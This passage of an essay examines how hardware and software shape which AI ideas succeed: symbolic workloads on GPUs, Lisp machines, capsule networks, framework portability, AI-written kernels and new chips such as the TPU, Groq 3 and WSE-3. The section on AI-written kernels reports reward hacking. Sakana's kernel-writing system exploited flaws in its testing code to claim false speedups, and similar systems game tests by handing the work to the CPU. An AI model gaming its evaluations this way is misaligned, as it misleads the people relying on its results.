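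Industrial problems can have millions of clauses. For each variable, the solver keeps a list of the clauses that a change might affect, and the entries are scattered around memory. The list it reads next depends on the value it has just worked out, so spare arithmetic units can't start on it early. Two solvers working on different problems soon need different instructions, so GPU threads in the same group have to take turns. Searching through game positions causes the same trouble, as does running ordinary programs, where each instruction can lead to a different part of the code.

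### What the measurements show

*Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu et al., 2024) timed seven neuro-symbolic systems on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card. Symbolic steps took between 27% and 92% of the running time. In NVSA, an IBM system that solves visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, they took 92% of the time but contained only 19% of the arithmetic, so each symbolic operation took on average about 50 times as long as a neural one.

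The same group later tested six more systems on a workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, and found that symbolic and probabilistic steps took 35% to 64% of the running time (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *REASON*). In AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry prover, these steps took 64% of the time but contained only 19% of the floating-point arithmetic, so each operation took about 7 times as long as one in the rest of the system. This ratio and the earlier one probably overstate the gap, because they leave out the comparisons and address calculations that make up much of the work of logic.

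The two papers also measured how busy the GPU was during individual operations:

| Operation | Arithmetic units in use | Share of peak throughput | Memory bandwidth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (2024 tests) | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| NVSA's symbolic vector steps (2024 tests) | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| Matrix multiplication (2026 tests) | 98% | 97% | 40% |
| Logic (2026 tests) | 29% | 15% | 70% |

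NVSA's symbolic steps are quite regular, multiplying and adding long lists of numbers element by element with little branching. They are slow because of memory traffic. About half of the system's running time went on moving data, mostly from the CPU to the GPU. Logic itself branches much more. In the 2026 tests, only about 54% of the threads in a group were active on average when running logic, compared with 96% for matrix multiplication.

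These figures understate the slowdown on a data-centre chip. The 2024 comparison used 32-bit matrix multiplication, which does not use Tensor Cores. On an H100, 16-bit matrix multiplication is about 15 times faster than 32-bit, which would raise the slowdown of NVSA's vector steps from about 32 times to about 470 times.

Special hardware helps, but how much depends on what you compare it with. In simulation, the 2024 paper's chip design for NVSA-style vectors ran such work up to about a thousand times faster than a V100 GPU. The 2026 design, a small co-processor for logic and probability that sits beside the GPU's own units, was 12 times faster than the A6000 but only 1.6 times faster than the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. It also used far less energy than any of the GPUs (268 times less than the A100), which matters a great deal for a robot but less for a lab testing whether an idea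 works.

### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation project

Symbolic AI once had its own machines. Lisp, the main language of AI research at the time, lets a program store any type of data anywhere, so the computer has to check before each operation whether it has a number, a list or something else. On an ordinary processor, those checks took extra instructions. The Lisp machine, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed in the 1970s, stored a tag for each item's type, and later models checked the tag while doing the arithmetic. The hardware also helped reclaim memory that a program no longer needed, which Lisp systems had to do constantly.

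MIT had built over 30 of these machines by 1979. Two companies, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics, grew out of the project, and Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own. By 1988 the industry had sold perhaps 7,000.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a larger effort, the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build highly parallel computers for logic programming. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives the conclusions. The planners aimed for speeds of 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. The project produced working parallel machines and influential research on programming languages, but it failed commercially.

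Ordinary processors overtook both Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation project's computers, because millions of customers paid for their improvement while only a few thousand paid for Lisp machines. From the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, ordinary processors became about 50% faster every year. At that rate, they would catch up with a special chip that was five times faster but never improved in about four years. Better compilers also removed many of the type checks that the special hardware had sped up. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics closed in 1996. Symbolics' operating system now runs on ordinary laptops, and researchers wrote a compiler that lets the Fifth Generation project's language run on standard computers.

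The episode is good evidence that specialised hardware with a small market loses to mass-market chips that improve quickly, but poor evidence that symbolic AI declined because of hardware. Under Hooker's hardware lottery, ideas with chips made for them should do well, but symbolic AI had such chips and still declined. Ordinary processors kept improving for decades and could run the same programs, but those programs did not lead to general intelligence.

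Symbolic AI had other problems. Experts had to write its rules by hand, and the resulting systems broke down on cases nobody had foreseen. Searches also grew exponentially. If every extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possibilities, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more choices. Better guesses about where to look help far more, and neural networks now supply them. So the 1980s provide little evidence about how far symbolic methods could go with learned guidance, or whether the combination would need special chips.

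### Tools on ordinary processors

In most neuro-symbolic work at large AI companies today, a neural network running on GPUs proposes something, and a symbolic program running on ordinary processors checks it or carries it out.

Theorem proving works this way. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. A language model writes a proof, Lean reports the first error, and the model tries again. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

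AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, divides the work in the same way to search for better programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, ordinary code runs and scores each version, and the next round starts from the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method derived from a 1969 algorithm.

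Agents that write and run code use the arrangement most. Raj, Kundu and colleagues timed five kinds of agent in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025). Tools running on ordinary processors took up to about 88% of the total time in tasks such as searching a large set of documents or working out the shapes of molecules. For a coding agent, running the code took 25% to 38% of the time on one machine and up to 65% on another with a faster GPU. When running the code takes 65% of the time, even an infinitely fast GPU would make the agent only about 1.5 times as fast.

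The models in these tests had at most 32 billion weights, and larger ones would spend more of the time on the GPU. Some of the researchers also work for Intel, which sells ordinary processors. But *AgentCgroup* (2026) found something similar in 144 coding tasks, where the language model accounted for only 40–45% of the time. Starting the agent and its isolated workspace, which has little to do with symbolic computation, took another 31–48%.

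The two kinds of chip mostly work one at a time, so the GPU idles while tools run. Companies can use that idle time to process other users' requests. Raj and colleagues limited how many tool-heavy requests ran at once, so that different requests used the two chips at the same time. This let one agent service handle 1.7 times as many requests.

The market for ordinary processors has changed accordingly. Intel's chief executive said in April 2026 that data centres had gone from about one ordinary processor for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and that the ratio was heading towards one to one, according to Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026). Server processors used to arrive in one or two weeks, but AMD's were taking eight to twelve weeks and some of Intel's up to six months. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* that by July Chinese cloud companies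 were under pressure to sign long-term supply commitments.

The ratio comes from a man who sells the processors, and agents may not be the only cause of the demand. *'CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive attributed it to the growing use of AI models in general. Still, longer waits and higher prices are hard to explain without a real increase in demand. The waits also suggest that a delay of this type would last a few months, since a lab that finds it needs more symbolic computation can order standard chips.

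### Symbolic steps inside training

It is easy to put a symbolic program inside the training loop if the network only needs to know whether its output is correct. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its Lean-based prover, on millions of problems by rewarding it when Lean accepted a proof. Gradients didn't have to pass back through Lean, so Lean could run on CPUs.

It is much harder when the network has to learn from the details of the reasoning. In the Pathfinder test, a program has to decide whether dashes in an image connect two dots. A network estimates the probability that each pair of neighbouring squares is linked, and a logic program works out whether the links form a path. The training data contain only a "yes" or "no" for each image. To correct the network, the logic program has to calculate how much each estimated link contributed to the answer, so it must keep track of how it derived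 every conclusion.

The combination reached 87% accuracy on this test, against 71% for a neural network alone. On a harder version it reached 89%, while the network alone got 50%, no better than guessing. But Scallop, the leading software for such programs, runs the logic on ordinary processors, and training took 41 hours.

*Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) moved the logic to the GPU. Its compiler turns each rule into operations on whole tables, such as sorting a table or matching the rows of two tables, which thousands of threads can share. Pathfinder training fell to 32 hours. The speedup ranged from 1.2 to 16 times across the training tasks and was largest for a maze game that needs a lot of logic. Existing programs ran without changes, so one team's work on the compiler saved everyone who uses the language from rewriting their programs for the GPU.

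This is a fairly good sign for recasting symbolic work for GPUs, but it has limits. Datalog is a restricted language that suits table operations. The networks were small, and Lobster ran 40% slower than Scallop on the shortest sequence in a biology task because there was too little work to run in parallel. *Dolphin* (2024), which introduces a rival framework, reports that earlier attempts to move logic onto GPUs often ran into memory limits.

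### Thousands of exchanges a second

Dividing neural and symbolic work between processors suits today's agents because each side does a lot of work before handing over to the other. A language model with 70 billion weights needs at least 21 milliseconds per token on an H100, so a 20-microsecond hand-over hardly matters. The delay would matter if the neural and symbolic steps were both tiny and each needed the other's result.

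Suppose a small network on an H100 GPU picks each step in a chain of reasoning, and a symbolic program on one CPU core carries it out. The network has 10 million 16-bit weights, which fit in the GPU's on-chip cache. Its 20 million operations take 0.02 microseconds at full speed, but launching the kernel takes 10 microseconds. Suppose also that copying a short message between the GPU and the CPU takes 10 microseconds each way, and that the symbolic step takes 20 microseconds.

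One exchange then takes about 50 microseconds (10 + 10 + 0.02 + 10 + 20), which allows 20,000 exchanges a second. The GPU does useful arithmetic for 0.04% of the time. A long training run might need a trillion exchanges, which would take about 19 months.

Running 1,000 separate chains together makes ordinary processors the bottleneck. The arithmetic for all the chains takes 20 microseconds, and the launch and copies take about as long as before, so the GPU's part of the round takes 50 microseconds. The 1,000 symbolic steps take 312 microseconds on a 64-core processor. The whole round therefore takes about 362 microseconds, or 0.36 microseconds per exchange, and a trillion exchanges take about four days. Keeping up with this one GPU would take about 400 cores.

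Game-playing programs have used the same technique for years. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess and Go program, alternated between a tree search and a neural network. It evaluated about 80,000 chess positions a second by sending them to the network in groups. DeepMind later released a version of the search that runs entirely on accelerators and processes many games in parallel.

Batching doesn't help if the idea needs one long chain in which every step depends on the one before. A chip with logic units beside the GPU's arithmetic units, as in the *REASON* design, could remove the copies and perhaps the launch. Each exchange would still need 20 microseconds for the symbolic step, so the chain would run at most 2.5 times faster and the trillion exchanges would take almost eight months. Any further gain would require speeding up the symbolic step, which already runs on the kind of processor that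 suits it best.

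## Whether an idea gets a fair test on software built for something else

The estimates so far assume that somebody has written a good kernel for the new idea, but usually nobody has. Most researchers write their first version in a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, which supplies fast kernels for common operations. If the idea needs an operation that the framework lacks, they have to build it from the operations available, and the result can run far more slowly than the chip allows.

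### How a good idea comes to look bad

Suppose a university group has 1,000 GPU-hours to compare a new idea with a standard network. One training run of the standard network takes 10 hours, so the group can try 100 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and how far each training step moves the weights. The new idea runs 30 times slower because it has no good kernel, so the group can try only three combinations. If one combination in twenty works well for each method, the group has a 99% chance of finding a good one for the standard network and a 14% chance for the new idea.

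The group could shrink the models instead and keep its 100 runs. But some ideas show their value only at a larger size, as neural networks did. Either way, the group publishes a weak result. Readers reasonably conclude that the idea is unpromising, so nobody writes the kernel that might have changed the result.

Few people can write good kernels. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), a paper on Nvidia's library of kernels for neural networks, described writing them as "difficult and time-consuming" work that programmers have to repeat as new processors emerge. Using the library in a popular image-recognition framework made a standard model 36% faster. Nvidia redoes this work for common operations whenever it releases a new chip, but the inventor of an unusual operation has to do it alone. In *Tensor Comprehensions*, Vasilache, Zinenko and colleagues (2018) presented a tool that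 turns a short mathematical description into a kernel. They thought the slower speed of newly invented operations was limiting innovation.

### Capsule networks

The best-documented case is the capsule network, which Hooker also used as her example. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a vector, which is a short list of numbers. The vector's length is the probability that a certain object or part is in the image, and its direction describes the object's position, size and angle. Geoffrey Hinton and others hoped that the network would represent a face as eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right arrangement, and so recognise it from any viewpoint.

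Each capsule *i* in one layer sends every capsule *j* in the next layer a vote *u*ᵢⱼ, its prediction of what *j*'s vector should be. A procedure called routing then decides how much each vote counts:

*c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ)

*v*ⱼ = *g*(Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢⱼ)

*b*ᵢⱼ ← *b*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ · *v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the vector of capsule *j*, *g* shrinks its length to less than one, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the vote. The score *b*ᵢⱼ rises when a vote points the same way as *v*ⱼ, so votes that agree with the majority count for more in the next round. The network repeats the three steps a few times for every image.

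*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) describes the trouble Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google had running capsule networks on accelerators. Their capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the weights of an ordinary image network, according to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022). It still ran much more slowly in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. Barham and Isard found that the easiest and fastest way to run it in either framework was to build the capsule operations out of existing ones, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary.

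Barham and Isard also tried tools that write kernels automatically. Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a capsule kernel that beat a hand-written one, but a full model needs many kernels. In another test, an hour-long search for a kernel for ordinary convolution, the basic operation of image networks, produced one that was about eight times too slow. They concluded that researchers fall off a "performance cliff" when they try a computation that nobody has yet identified as important.

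This shows that capsule networks had a handicap, but not that they would have succeeded without it. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) tested 121 versions of the original design, CapsNet, and found that it didn't work as its inventors intended. In one version with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. In the second and third layers, a capsule sent its votes to fewer than two targets on average, whatever the image showed, so the network hardly arranged parts into wholes. The paper traced the dead capsules to gradients that shrink towards zero during training, which a faster kernel would not fix.

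The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues knew of classified 60% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, against about 91% for the best transformers. That gap exaggerates the difference in merit, because the leading transformers were trained with far more compute and data. Better evidence comes from earlier work they cite, in which adding layers to several capsule designs didn't make them more accurate. Researchers learned this with small networks on ordinary GPUs, so slow software didn't stop them from finding out what was wrong.

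Some of the worst inefficiencies also came from the capsule design. According to *Learning with Capsules*, a standard capsule network for images 512 pixels square would need about two quadrillion weights. Researchers reduced this to about 1.5 million by letting capsules vote only for nearby capsules, which saved more than any kernel could have.

Capsules are still used only on small problems. *MSPCaps* (2025) introduces a new capsule design and compares it with nine others on handwritten digits, house numbers and thumbnail photographs, using a single gaming graphics card. Hooker's example therefore supports her claim about speed much better than the claim that hardware held back a good idea. Part of the idea may have survived in transformers. *Learning with Capsules* points out that attention also measures agreement between vectors, and attention can do this with ordinary matrix multiplication.

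### Moving software between chips

A researcher whose idea runs badly on one chip might try another. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how well that works. The team, which included Hooker, chose more than 60 functions from each of three frameworks, taking the 20 used most in a large collection of public code and a random sample of the rest. They then ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on a GPU and a TPU.

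| | Failed at least partly on the GPU | Failed at least partly on the TPU | Ran slower on the TPU than on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Popular functions were not much more reliable. On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed at least partly. Across the frameworks, functions most often failed because nobody had written a kernel for them on that chip. Of the PyTorch functions that did run, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU. The largest slowdown was in a function that sorts a list, which took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long.

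The slowdowns are less alarming than they look, because most of the tests finish so quickly that any fixed startup time makes up most of the total. Mince and colleagues mention that TPU software sometimes has to recompile a kernel when the size of its input changes. That would add little time to a program that compiles a kernel once and runs it a million times. Convolution, which ran for 46 milliseconds on the GPU, was only 1.5 times slower on the TPU. The researchers acknowledge that real training runs differ from their tests. They also used a 2022 version of PyTorch, so the exact rates are out of date.

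The most useful result is that JAX ran well on the same TPU that PyTorch ran badly on, because Google built JAX with the TPU's compiler in mind, while PyTorch's TPU support came later as a separate library. Much of the loss therefore came from software, which programmers can fix without waiting for a new chip. But the study covers existing functions with millions of users, whereas a newly invented function has no test suite and no company maintaining it.

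### A fairer test

A researcher can reduce these problems by reporting several comparisons instead of one. Suppose a new method needs a hundredth as many examples as a standard network to reach the same accuracy, but does ten times as many operations on each example. Its slowdown is 30 with today's software, and a roofline calculation suggests that a good kernel could reduce that to 3.

| What the comparison holds equal | What the new method needs, relative to the standard network |
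|---|---|
| Data | 0.01 times as many examples |
| Operations | 0.1 times as many |
| Time, with today's software | 3 times as long |
| Time, with a good kernel | 0.3 times as long |

Someone who saw only the third row would drop the method, even though a few weeks of programming might make it three times faster than its rival. Each of these comparisons can also be misleading.

Comparing two methods at equal GPU time reflects what a lab pays for. Training the largest Llama 2 model took about 1.72 million GPU-hours (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025, *Beyond Moore's Law*), so a method that runs eight times slower would need nearly 14 million for the same number of operations. But the result of an equal-time comparison depends on the software as well as the idea. The comparison also favours the standard network, because its users have spent years finding good settings. Giving both methods the same number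 of tuning runs, instead of the same number of hours, removes some of this advantage.

Comparing methods at equal numbers of operations ignores the time a chip spends moving data. SLIDE, the CPU program for sparse networks, reduced arithmetic far more than running time. If no programmer could make a method run near a chip's full speed, this comparison overstates how well the method can perform.

Comparing methods on **equal data** favours those that do a lot of computation on each example. That advantage hardly matters when more examples are easy to get, as ordinary text has been, but it matters much more when the goal is to learn a job from a few months of experience.

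Measuring how a method's error falls as compute grows is the best protection against dismissing an idea too early, but it needs a wide range of sizes. Suppose a standard method's error falls by 10% each time its compute doubles. A new method starts with twice the error, but its error falls by 15% per doubling. It will overtake the standard method after about 12 doublings, at 4,500 times the compute. If its error falls by only 12% per doubling, it needs about 31 doublings, or roughly 2 billion times the compute, which nobody will buy. A group that can afford only two doublings would see the ratio of the errors fall from 2 to 1.78 at the 15% rate and to 1.91 at the 12% rate. Noise between training runs could easily hide the difference.

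Small-scale tests can also make a new idea look better than it is. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers in machine translation often improved small systems by building in knowledge of grammar. Google tested the promising methods at industrial scale, but their advantages did not last as the data grew, and its system was still essentially a large table of phrases when Google retired it.

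The speed of a good kernel is the hardest to judge. Two teams measured what slows capsule networks down and reached different conclusions. *CapsAcc* (2018) identifies arithmetic as the bottleneck, especially the step that shrinks each vector. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) identifies memory traffic, although tripling the memory bandwidth made routing only 26% faster. If computation and memory transfers didn't overlap, bandwidth was the limit for about 30% of the time. Both teams timed existing programs, and a better program may not have the same bottleneck.

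A calculation from the chip's specifications can also overstate the slowdown if whoever makes it misses a programming trick. In the original CapsNet, 1,152 capsules each send votes of 16 numbers to 10 capsules, or 184,320 numbers per image. At 16 bits per number, the votes for 300 images take up 111 million bytes. They don't fit in the H100's 50-million-byte cache, so the chip has to keep fetching them from memory, which gives routing the usual slowdown of about 295. But each image's routing is independent of the others, so a programmer could route 100 images at a time, keep the votes in the cache and reduce the slowdown to about 15, the limit of the ordinary arithmetic units.

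### Kernels written by AI

The largest change since 2019 is that AI can write kernels. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a system Meta built to write kernels for its own accelerator. A language model receives the description of a PyTorch function and three example kernels, then writes a new one. Other programs compile and test it, and the model uses the error messages to try again, up to 45 times per function in a standard run.

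TritorX produced kernels that passed all their tests for 481 of 568 functions, or 85%. It used models that anyone can download, and it takes a few hours to work through the whole set. Hammond and colleagues imagine writing all the kernels for a new chip overnight. The 568 exclude functions that the chip can't support or that were hard to test, and the team tested only whether the kernels gave the right answers, not whether they were fast.

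Speed is easy to measure, so the same loop could optimise for it, but the system may then find ways to score well without writing faster code. In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard PyTorch versions. Outsiders soon found that some of the speedups were false, and the company admitted that its system had exploited flaws in the testing code. Hammond and colleagues added a checking program because systems like theirs often game the test, for instance by passing the work to the CPU or to another function. Testing a new idea fairly with AI-written code requires similar checks, since a false speedup would make a bad idea look good.

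With those checks, this kind of help suits an unproven idea well. TritorX tested each kernel by comparing its output with that of a slow, correct version on an ordinary processor, and the inventor of a new operation normally has a slow version already. For the university group in the example, a kernel that cut the slowdown from 30-fold to 5-fold would allow 20 runs instead of three, raising the chance of finding good settings from 14% to 64%. The group also would not have to persuade an expert to spend weeks on an idea that has no results yet.

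AI that can write kernels should shorten delays caused by missing software, perhaps by a lot, but do little about delays caused by the chip, because no kernel can exceed the chip's limits.

### Does the best method win anyway?

In their essay for SIGARCH, a computer-architecture society, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg ask whether a method that isn't built on matrix multiplication would ever get a fair evaluation on today's hardware. They suggest that chips have already become too specialised if they can't adapt to new approaches as they appear. They also cite a finding that doubling a language model's compute reduces its error by only about 5%, and take this as a reason to look for better algorithms instead of bigger machines.

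The reply is that a rival to deep learning deserves to lose if it can't keep improving with more compute on common hardware. This draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that researchers who build in their own knowledge of a problem lose in the end.

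That last step goes further than Sutton's lesson. He compared general methods with methods that build in human knowledge, but a sparse or strongly recurrent network can be just as general as a transformer, and it might improve with compute just as reliably on hardware built for it. The lesson is an answer to the hardware lottery only if performance on common hardware ranks general methods in roughly the right order, and Sutton's examples don't establish that.

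The history of machine translation partly supports each side. Google showed in 2005 that its statistical system got steadily better with more text and more processors. Commercial systems then led the rankings for translation into English until 2013, when an academic group with modest hardware won thanks to KenLM, a more efficient software library. Saphra and colleagues conclude that gaps in scale tend to be temporary, which supports Sutton's side. But neural networks running on newer hardware then abruptly overtook the statistical method. For about a decade, the method that scaled best on the available machines was not the best method, though the field switched quickly once the machines changed.

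More retests would help settle this. Researchers could take ideas that others dropped partly because they were slow, use AI to write good kernels for them, and compare them with transformers at equal data, operations and time over a wide range of sizes. If hardware has held back good ideas, some of them should win at equal operations, and their lead should grow with size. If the reply is right, most should lose even with good kernels. The few cases so far tend to support the reply. ParaRNN gave nonlinear recurrent networks a fast implementation, and they only tied with transformers. Capsule networks had faults unrelated to speed.

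Two or three cases are too few to settle the question, and they are not a random sample, because people retest ideas they already expect to run reasonably well on GPUs. It would also help to see what happens when an operation suddenly becomes much faster. If results in papers that use it then improve quickly, its slowness was probably holding them back. Neither kind of evidence covers ideas that researchers never tried because they could see in advance that they would run badly on a GPU.

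## How long it takes to build a new kind of chip

If an idea still runs far too slowly after good programmers have optimized it as far as they can, the lab that wants to use it needs a different chip. In 2020 Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Recent projects suggest that her time estimate was about right but her cost estimate was far too low.

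### The stages of a chip project

Engineers begin with the chip's architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units and how much memory it will have, and how data will travel between them. They then design the circuits and verify them, mostly by simulating the design to find mistakes before they become expensive to fix. Next, they send the design to a factory and wait months for the first chips, known as first silicon. If these have a serious fault, the engineers correct the design and wait again. Volume production comes last, along with the servers, power and cooling the chips need.

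These are rough estimates for a large AI chip, in months:

| Stage | If all goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | 12 |
| Circuit design and verification | 9 | 24 |
| Making and testing first silicon | 4 | 9 |
| Corrections and a second attempt | 0 | 9 |
| Volume production and installation | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 66 |

Costs depend heavily on the manufacturing process, which the industry names in nanometres (smaller is newer). The consultancy International Business Strategies has put the average cost of designing a chip at about $50 million at 28 nanometres and over $500 million at 5 nanometres. Start-ups often spend less than these averages, but more than Hooker's figure of $30 million. Etched (2026), a start-up that makes chips for running LLMs, had raised $800 million by the time it announced its first working chip.

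The software for a new chip can take longer to develop than the chip itself. Google's TPU reached data centres in 2015, yet a 2022 version of PyTorch still ran badly on TPUs. AI that writes kernels should shorten software development more than any other stage.

### Google's first TPU

The first TPU is the usual example of a fast chip project. Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on its spare servers. In 2013 its engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that Google then designed, verified, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

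The team built the chip quickly in large part by leaving things out. The chip only ran trained networks, and Google bought GPUs to train them. It came on a card that fitted into a hard-disk slot in existing servers, and the server sent it instructions, so the team did not have to design circuits for fetching them. Control circuits, which are hard to design, took up 2% of the chip. The engineers also omitted support for sparse computation "for time-to-deploy reasons". They knew what the chip had to run, since six applications made up 95% of Google's demand and Google was the only customer.

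Google's team was also lucky. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, say that such chips usually take several years to develop, and quote the project's leader as saying that Google shipped the first silicon without any fixes. According to Google Cloud, the chip was running applications in the data centres 22 days after the first tests.

The TPU's hurried design mainly slowed networks that needed a lot of memory traffic. The chip had to do about 1,350 multiplications per byte of weights to reach its peak speed. The two recurrent networks among the six applications did only 64 and 96, which limited them to 5% and 7% of that peak. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the memory of a GPU of the time would have tripled the speed it achieved. Even so, it was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and GPUs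 used alongside it. A TPU that could also train networks followed in 2017.

Google had an easier job than a lab with an unfamiliar new idea would have. Dense matrix multiplication is the simplest computation to build a chip for, and Google already had products that depended on it. The 15 months it took to build the chip also exclude the seven years in which Google could have built one but saw no reason to.

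### Chips with the memory beside the arithmetic

Many of the losses described so far come from slow memory. GPUs use separate memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A few companies instead put the weights in SRAM, the fast memory used for on-chip caches. SRAM delivers far more data per second but takes up far more space per byte.

Two such chips are on sale in quantity. Nvidia sells the Groq 3, and Cerebras sells the WSE-3, a single chip the size of a dinner plate. The table compares them with GPUs on a computation that uses each weight once, and on a network with the brain's 10^14 connections at three bytes each.

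| | H100 | Rubin | Groq 3 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory (billion bytes) | 80 | 288 | 0.5 | 44 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 150 | 21,000 |
| Slowdown if each weight is used once | 295 | 456 | 4 | about 1 |
| Chips needed to store the brain-sized network | 3,750 | 1,040 | 600,000 | 6,800 |

The Groq 3's memory figures come from Nvidia, and the WSE-3's come from Monitor's *Nvidiin tekmec Cerebras pravi, da so zopet oživil Moorov zakon*. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations a second for the WSE-3, but that includes a claimed eightfold gain from skipping zeros. Without that gain, the chip does about 16 quadrillion operations a second, less than one for each byte it can read from memory, so its arithmetic rarely has to wait for memory. If the eightfold gain holds for scattered zeros, it would also matter for sparse networks, since Nvidia's chips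 gain only a factor of two from skipping them.

#### Groq

Groq's project went badly, and six years passed between its first chip and full production of its third. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, a newsletter from SemiAnalysis, say that Groq sent its first chip to the factory in 2020, using an old 14-nanometre process. The company never sold its second, because the links between chips could not reach the advertised speed. The third works, and in December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's designs and hired its founder. CNBC put the price at $20 billion, though Nvidia denied having bought the company, according to ARY News' *Nvidia signs licensing deal with AI rival Groq, hires founder Jonathan Ross* (2025). Nvidia announced full production eight months later, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*. It could move that quickly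 because Groq had already designed the chip.

The Groq 3 would help most with recurrent computation. An H100 takes 10 microseconds to read the weights of a layer with a state of 4,096 numbers, and a Groq 3 takes about 0.2. It could also help with a learning rule that changes every weight after every token. For a model with 50 GB of weights, a hundred H100s would take 0.3 milliseconds to read and rewrite them, and a hundred Groq 3 chips would take about 0.007. Learning from 6 trillion tokens one at a time would therefore take 57 years on the H100s and 15 months on the Groq chips. Delays between chips would lengthen both times, and somebody would have to write the training software, since Nvidia sells the Groq 3 for running models, not training them.

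Groq's chip is a poor choice for symbolic computation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026) explains that in Groq's original design the compiler schedules the whole calculation in advance, which is hard when a program's next step depends on its latest result. For a similar reason, Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia's customers to keep running attention layers on GPUs and to use Groq chips for the more predictable feed-forward layers.

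#### Cerebras

Cerebras is the best example of a company that built a new kind of chip and survived independently, and it took about a decade to establish itself. It was founded in 2015 and had revenue of $78.7 million in 2023, according to CNews' *Создатель «самого большого в мире процессора» отказался от IPO* (2025). In the first half of 2024, 87% of its revenue came from one customer in Abu Dhabi. It went public in May 2026 and now expects revenue of $940–960 million for the year, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). It has $26.1 billion of contracted work, mostly for OpenAI. Its next processor is in testing, and the target for the system built around it is summer 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026).

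Cerebras's WSE-3 is probably the most useful chip now on sale for testing unconventional ideas. It has 900,000 cores and enough fast memory for a sparse network with 14 billion connections, so it suits sparse and recurrent computation, and it could hold a small model that keeps learning. But Cerebras grew by selling fast inference for existing LLMs. In its cloud, AMD's GPUs now process the prompts and Cerebras's chips generate the answers, much as Nvidia combines Rubin with Groq.

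#### Graphcore

Graphcore, a British company, built a processor that was even better suited to irregular work. Its 2020 version had 1,472 cores, each able to run its own program, and 900 megabytes of memory on the chip. Branching slows the chip little, so it could have helped with scattered sparsity and some symbolic computation. Graphcore reported revenue of only $2.7 million for 2022. SoftBank bought it in 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than its investors had put in.

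Its failure fits Hooker's argument, because the chip best suited to unusual ideas found the fewest buyers. But it isn't clear evidence, because the company also had to compete with Nvidia's software, and the small on-chip memory became a handicap as models grew.

#### Etched

Etched, by contrast, fixed the transformer's patterns of calculation and memory access in the circuits of its chip, Sohu, according to Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*. The company says it went from seed funding to working silicon in under three years and got the chip right at the first attempt. The first chips were produced in early 2026, and Etched planned to ship racks that summer, according to ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса* (2026). It aims for a billion watts of capacity in 2027.

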